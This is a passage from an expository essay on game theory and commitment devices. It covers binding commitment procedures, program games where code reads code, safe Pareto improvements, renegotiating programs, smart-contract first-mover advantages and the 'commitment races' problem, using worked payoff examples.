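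Cara can deter Dan only by threatening an outcome that gives Ann 2, Ben 5, and Cara and Dan −2 each. The threat works only if Ann would choose that outcome, and she won't if she can get 3 elsewhere. Cara therefore offers everyone 1 instead of 3, Dan backs down, and they all get 1.

Xiong (2018), in *Commitment Design*, a preliminary draft, proposed a procedure that avoids this problem for any number of players. It has up to *K* rounds:

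1. In a fixed order, each player announces a complete strategy for the game.
2. In the same order, each player accepts or rejects the whole set of announced strategies.
3. If everyone accepts, the strategies become binding and the players carry them out.
4. If anyone rejects them, the announcements lapse and the next round begins. After the last round, the players play the game without commitments.

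In the caps example, one round is enough. Suppose Rose announces that she will hand over her cap. If Bill announced that he would keep his, she would reject the plan to avoid getting −1, and both would end up with 0. So he announces that he will hand his over too, and both accept.

The general proof compares *K* rounds with *K* − 1. Any player can reject the first round's plan and move on to the rest, so an extra round never makes anyone worse off. If the later rounds would lead to an inefficient outcome, the players can use the extra round to agree on something better for everyone. A game with finitely many outcomes allows only finitely many such improvements, so the players reach an efficient outcome if *K* is one more than the number of outcomes. Under the same assumption about indifference that Arieli and colleagues make, every equilibrium in which players act rationally at each step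 is efficient. Without that assumption, Xiong proves only that at least one such equilibrium is efficient.

The two results are consistent because they assume different procedures. Under Arieli and colleagues' procedure, players commit to one decision at a time and can't take a commitment back if the others respond badly. Under Xiong's, an announcement binds nobody until everyone has accepted the whole plan. Under that procedure, Cara could propose the outcome worth 3 to everyone without giving up her threat, because her proposal would lapse if Dan announced anything that made her reject the plan.

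Xiong's procedure also requires a stronger enforcer. The enforcer must bind players to complete strategies and, if anyone breaks a commitment, impose a penalty on every player that is worse than any outcome of the game. Xiong's main version also imposes this penalty if the players never agree, so that the procedure covers games in which they act at the same time.

This can make the last round less effective. With a single round, Rose would accept even −1 to avoid the penalty, so Bill could take advantage of her if she offered her cap. She therefore announces that she will keep it, and Bill does the same. With two rounds, both players know that rejecting the first plan would leave each of them with 0, so they agree to swap in the first round.

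Both papers assume that the players know one another's payoffs and can reason backwards from the end of the procedure, even though its designer doesn't know the payoffs. These are strong assumptions for strangers. Some other designs also combine gradual commitment with the chance to hold back. In *Coordinating by Not Committing* (Dutta and Ishii, 2014), players can simultaneously give up some of their options in each of several periods. This leads to a single, efficient outcome in the stag hunt, which is the game that a signing fee creates in the escrow.

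In *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025), players promise each other money in small, capped steps over several rounds, and the rounds continue only while everyone consents. Starting from almost any equilibrium, the players can reach every division of the largest possible total payoff that makes each of them better off than at the start. They therefore have many efficient equilibria to choose from.

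Learning agents may also benefit from a commitment stage. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, agents that could propose plans and choose whether to commit to them learned faster and earned higher rewards than agents trained with the comparison methods.

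## Agreeing on how to divide the gains

Parties who all want an agreement may want different ones. In the custody game of Kalai and colleagues, two parents, here Rose and Bill, each insist or yield (Rose's payoff comes first):

| | Bill insists | Bill yields |
|---|---|---|
| Rose insists | 0, 0 | 3, 2 |
| Rose yields | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |

Each wants exactly one parent to yield, and would like it to be the other. Suppose both submit a program that carries out a plan only if the other program names the same one:

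```
MyPlanOnly(opponent):
    if opponent's plan = my plan:
        do my part in the plan
    else:
        insist
```

Rose's plan is for her to insist and Bill to yield, and Bill's plan is the reverse. Because the plans don't match, both programs insist and both parents get 0. Either parent would have got 2 by naming the other's plan, but if both had done so, the plans would still have differed.

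Naming a plan therefore has the same payoffs as insisting or yielding without any programs. Rose does better to name her own plan if she thinks there is more than a 40% chance that Bill will name it too. In one equilibrium, each parent names their own plan 60% of the time, but the plans then match only 48% of the time, and each parent averages 1.2.

Being able to read code can even make stubbornness more attractive. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé give the example of two AI assistants scheduling a meeting for their owners. Slot 1 gives the first owner 3 and the second 1, slot 2 gives them 1 and 3, and slot 3 gives them 1 each. If the assistants choose different slots, both owners get 0. The second owner might submit a program that chooses slot 2 unless the other program always chooses slot 1, in which case it also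 chooses slot 1. If the first owner expects this, their best reply is a program that always chooses slot 1. If the second owner reasons the same way about the first, each submits a program that always chooses their own preferred slot, and both get 0.

Commitment devices make such disagreements more likely because, as the folk theorem shows, they add equilibria. In Kalai and colleagues' game where two players fight or relinquish, both fight if they can't make commitments, so there is no division to disagree about. With commitment devices, every division of 10 that gives each player at least 2 is an equilibrium. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that agreeing on one of these divisions may require the players to agree first on what would happen without a contract.

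### Tossing a coin

The parents could sign the sealed-envelope contract described earlier, which turns the numbers they submit into a fair coin toss and gives each parent 2.5 on average.

However, a parent who expects to win without the contract has no reason to sign it. If Rose thinks the chance that Bill will yield is above 5/6, she expects more than 2.5 from insisting. If Bill is equally confident that Rose will yield, they both refuse to sign, insist, and get 0. Sauerberg and Oesterheld describe this problem in the game of Chicken, where each of two drivers wants the other to swerve. They add that players may misrepresent their beliefs, since a driver who seems certain to keep going is more likely to make the other swerve.

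The parents may also disagree about the odds. Equal odds are an obvious choice when both parents are in the same position, but less so when one has more to lose. The contract could instead give Rose a 60% chance of custody by having each parent submit a number from 1 to 10 and letting her win on any six of the ten possible last digits of the sum.

### Applying a fairness rule

A program could calculate a fair division from the payoffs instead of naming a plan. Two strangers' programs would then agree without negotiation, as long as both used the same rule.

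Suppose Rose and Bill can earn 10 together, while without an agreement Rose gets 4 and Bill gets 0. They could split the total equally, which gives them 5 each, or split the gain of 6 equally, which gives Rose 7 and Bill 3. If Rose's program accepts only the second division and Bill's accepts only the first, they lose the whole gain of 6 over a difference of 2, and end up with 4 and 0.

Rose's program can reduce this loss without rewarding Bill for asking for more by randomly accepting his equal split 59% of the time. On average, he would then get 2.95, slightly less than the 3 he could have had by accepting her rule, and she would get 4.59 instead of 4. Together they would still lose about a quarter of the 10, compared with 60% if the program always rejected his split.

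A program should also treat its rule as a minimum. If Rose's rule gave her 5, Bill's rule gave him 3, and there was more than 8 to divide, any full division that gave each of them at least that much would satisfy both rules. If the programs required an exact match, at least one of them would reject every such division.

### Improving on whatever would have happened

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) studies agreements that players can accept without agreeing on what is fair or on what would happen otherwise. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to how players delegate or commit that leaves none of them worse off, however they would otherwise have played.

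In their example, two countries both want a desert that contains oil. Each can send an army and either demand the desert or refrain:

| | Second country demands | Second country refrains |
|---|---|---|
| First country demands | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| First country refrains | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both countries demand the desert, they go to war and each gets −3. They could instead leave their armies at home and send only their leaders. The payoffs would be the same, except that each country would get 1 if both leaders demanded the desert. But if only one country sends its army, it gets 5 and the other gets −5, so both countries always send armies.

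Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission of experts. The parliaments don't know what the commissions will do, but they can change the instructions in two ways:

1. The commissions must leave the armies at home.
2. Each parliament rewards its commission as if a clash between the leaders were a war, worth −3.

The commissions now face the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same choices. If one country would have demanded the desert and the other refrained, that still happens. If there would have been a war, the leaders clash instead and each country gets 1.

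The artificial penalty is essential. If the commissions were rewarded for the true result of a clash, they would always do better by demanding, so both would demand and each country would get 1. A country that had expected to get 2 would reject the arrangement.

The parliaments don't need to estimate the risk of war. If they expected the commissions to play the game's symmetric equilibrium, in which each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, the new instructions would raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

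Each parliament gives its instructions only if the other gives matching ones. Otherwise, it tells its commission to send the army and demand the desert. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that players can use this method to reach any safe Pareto improvement in a program equilibrium, as long as each player's default payoff is at least their minmax payoff.

The argument assumes that the commissions ignore strictly dominated options and play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels. In practice labels can matter, because a commission might be bolder when a mistake would embarrass a leader than when it would start a war, even if its own reward were the same. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest including such context in the description of the game, but they don't model it.

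They also consider instructions that can link the delegates' choices to any feasible outcome. The two parents could then hire lawyers to insist or yield for them, and pay the lawyers as if a stalemate were worth 0. If both lawyers insisted, the parents would toss a coin. The lawyers would bargain as hard as before, but a stalemate would now be worth 2.5 to each parent.

This doesn't work if the parents bargain for themselves, because a coin toss after a stalemate would make them more willing to insist. Sauerberg and Oesterheld require the new game to have the same strategic structure as the old one, so each player's new payoffs must equal the old ones multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. In the custody game, neither parent's payoff of 3 or 2 can rise without lowering the other's, so both must stay the same. That makes the multiplier 1 and the constant 0, so a stalemate must still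 be worth 0. Payments between the parents don't help either, because both good outcomes already produce the highest possible total of 5.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld's solution is to involve an outsider. Assume that the parents can measure their payoffs in money:

1. Each parent secretly writes "insist" or "yield" on a piece of paper.
2. One parent gets custody whatever they wrote, so they always have a total of 5 between them.
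3. They make payments so that each ends up with what the original game would have given them for those choices.
4. If they wrote the same word, each must end up with 0, and they pay the remaining 5 to the outsider.
5. Before any of this, they sell the outsider the right to that payment and split the price equally.

If the outsider expects each parent to write "insist" 60% of the time, the chance of a stalemate is 52% and the right is worth 2.6. The parents receive 1.3 each from the sale. If they play that way, they also get an average of 1.2 each from the game, for a total of 2.5 each. Unlike the coin toss, the sale also appeals to a parent who is sure the other will yield, since that parent still expects 3 from the game and gets another 1.3 from the sale.

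The sale must not affect how the parents play. They must not commit to particular choices beforehand, because they could raise the price by making a stalemate more likely. The outsider must have no influence over them. They must also not learn the price until afterwards, because knowing it could change what they expect from each other.

### Programs that renegotiate

Oesterheld and Conitzer's parliaments have no probabilities for what their commissions will do. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé study players who do form such beliefs, and who submit programs that maximise their expected payoffs. Each program has a default, which can bargain as aggressively as its owner likes, and a procedure for renegotiating:

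```
Renegotiator(opponent):
    if opponent does not renegotiate:
        return default(opponent)
    outcome = what the two defaults would do
    if both programs propose the same improvement on outcome:
        return my action in the improvement
    else:
        return my action in outcome
```

Suppose the defaults for the meeting always choose slots 1 and 2, so they clash and each owner gets 0. If both programs propose slot 3 whenever the defaults clash, each owner gets 1 instead. The procedure changes the outcome only when both programs propose the same improvement, so neither owner can lose by adding it, as long as no other program treats theirs worse for containing it.

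But the owners may propose different improvements, which brings back the original disagreement. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé therefore let each program specify a set of acceptable outcomes. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an outcome from the overlap such that no other outcome in the overlap would be better for everyone.

In the custody game, suppose both defaults insist. Rose's program accepts any outcome that gives Bill exactly 2 and Rose between 2 and 3. Bill's program accepts any outcome that gives Rose exactly 2 and Bill between 2 and 3. The only outcome in both sets gives them 2 each. The programs can produce it with a shared lottery in which each parent has a 40% chance of custody and there is a 20% chance of a stalemate:

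0.4 × 3 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 2.

The parents gain only 4 of the 5 available because neither offers the other more than 2. If Rose's program also accepted 2.5 each, Bill would have a reason to change his program so that it no longer accepted the outcome that gives her 3.

Renegotiation guarantees each player a payoff that DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé call the *Pareto meet minimum*, which is the lowest payoff that player gets in any efficient outcome. In the custody game, Rose gets 3 or 2 in the two efficient outcomes, and something in between if the players use a lottery, so her guarantee is 2.

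The set of outcomes a program accepts may also need to depend on the opponent's program. Suppose Bill's program would accept either 2 each or an outcome that gives Rose 2.7 and him 1.8. If Rose's program accepted 2 each from everyone, the selection rule might choose that, and she would get 0.7 less than she could have. Her program should therefore accept 2 each only when she would otherwise get less with that opponent.

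The guarantee holds only if programs can read one another exactly and players expect no punishment for renegotiating. Players must also expect that if they add outcomes of the kind in Rose's set, others won't respond by withdrawing offers. Players who are indifferent between accepting more outcomes and fewer must accept more. All players must use the same selection rule, but they have no reason to argue over which one, because they can get the same results under any rule by adjusting their sets.

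The guarantee's value depends on the game. In a game where two players each choose to fight or relinquish, one efficient outcome gives a player 0, so the guarantee is 0, even though each player could already get 2 by fighting.

Further rounds of renegotiation may add very little. Each player might concede only a tiny amount per round because they expect the other to concede almost everything in the last round. If both expect this, they finish only slightly above the guarantee. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé prove that this can happen with any fixed number of rounds.

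### Committing first

In the cases so far, neither party sees the other's commitment before choosing their own. A party who posts a visible, irrevocable contract first may be able to take most of the gains.

In *Game theory on the blockchain*, Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach represent a game as a tree with a branch for each possible move. A smart contract is a *cut*, which removes some of its owner's branches but always leaves a way to finish the game. Choosing a cut becomes an extra move at the start, and the players work backwards from the end of this larger game to find their best moves. If two players have contracts, whoever deploys first can make their cut depend on the other's contract. Deploying first is never a disadvantage in this model, because a player can deploy an empty contract.

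Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, give a simple example. Bill chooses whether to give Rose a coin, and Rose then chooses whether to destroy them both. Without contracts, Bill keeps the coin, because Rose would never carry out a threat to destroy them both. If she first deploys a contract that destroys them both unless he hands over the coin, he hands it over. But if Bill has already committed to keeping the coin whatever happens, her threat can't change his choice, so she has no reason to make it.

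The same advantage arises when the players have gains to divide. In the game where Rose and Bill each fight or relinquish, Rose could post a contract that offers Bill a lottery. If he signs, there is a 79% chance that she fights and he relinquishes, and a 21% chance of the reverse. If he doesn't sign, she fights. Bill gets at most 2 by refusing and an average of 2.1 by signing, so he signs, and Rose gets an average of 7.9. If Bill had posted first, he could have had the 7.9.

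A first mover can also try to stop the other side from committing. British prime ministers write secret letters telling submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. Landis and Schwartzbach imagine an enemy that can read the letters and has already committed to attacking if they order retaliation, so an order to retaliate would cause an attack rather than deter one.

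Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, worries that advanced AI systems could be drawn into a race to make commitments. His concern is with agents that care only about the consequences of their actions, not whether someone's past misconduct created their current options. Such an agent gives in to a threat if giving in is now the better option, so others gain by threatening it before it can commit to resisting.

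Agents in a race might commit before they know what others have done. If Rose and Bill post their contracts at almost the same time, each demanding 7.9, neither can sign the other's. They then fight and get 2 each, although they had 10 to share. In the dispute over the desert, if both sides committed early to demanding it, they would start a war.

An agent with little time may also choose a poor contract. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach found a fast way to solve games with two contracts in which players see every earlier move. Finding the equilibrium is computationally intractable in general if the game has hidden moves or an unlimited number of contracts.

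### Taking away the head start

A platform can remove the advantage of moving first by requiring everyone to submit at the same time. Program games already assume this. The programs can still respond to one another, but no player can write a program in response to another player's. Players may make incompatible demands even when they submit simultaneously, so they still need something like renegotiation. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé don't settle when players who move in turn would renegotiate, and note that a first mover's decision to renegotiate might reveal private information.

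On a public blockchain, submissions arrive one after another, so the players would have to seal them, which they could do by posting hashes of their programs and revealing the programs after the deadline. Bill then couldn't read Rose's program early unless she showed it to him. But if she did, he could check it against her hash and know that she couldn't back down. The platform could let players replace their hashes until the deadline, so that showing a program early wouldn't commit a player to it. But Rose might then use a separate contract to forfeit a large deposit if she replaced her hash, which would make her early demand credible again.

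Bill can also make early demands unprofitable by sometimes refusing them. If he considers 5 each fair and Rose demands 7.9, he could randomly sign half the time. She would then average 4.95, less than she would have got from an equal split. He would lose only 0.05 on average, because her offer is worth only 0.1 more to him than fighting. He would lose more by resisting a less extreme demand. If she demanded 6 and offered him 4, he could hold her to an average of 4.96 by signing 74% of the time, but he would lose 0.52 on average.

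This policy deters Rose only if she knows about it before she commits. If her contract is already in place, Bill's refusal hurts her but gains him nothing, so he would rather sign. He needs either an earlier commitment of his own or a disposition to refuse that others can predict. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that many people seem to have such a disposition, because unfair treatment makes them angry enough to retaliate at their own expense. Players may also resist coercion to maintain their reputation, but reputation gives little protection to an agent that deals with strangers through a new account each time.
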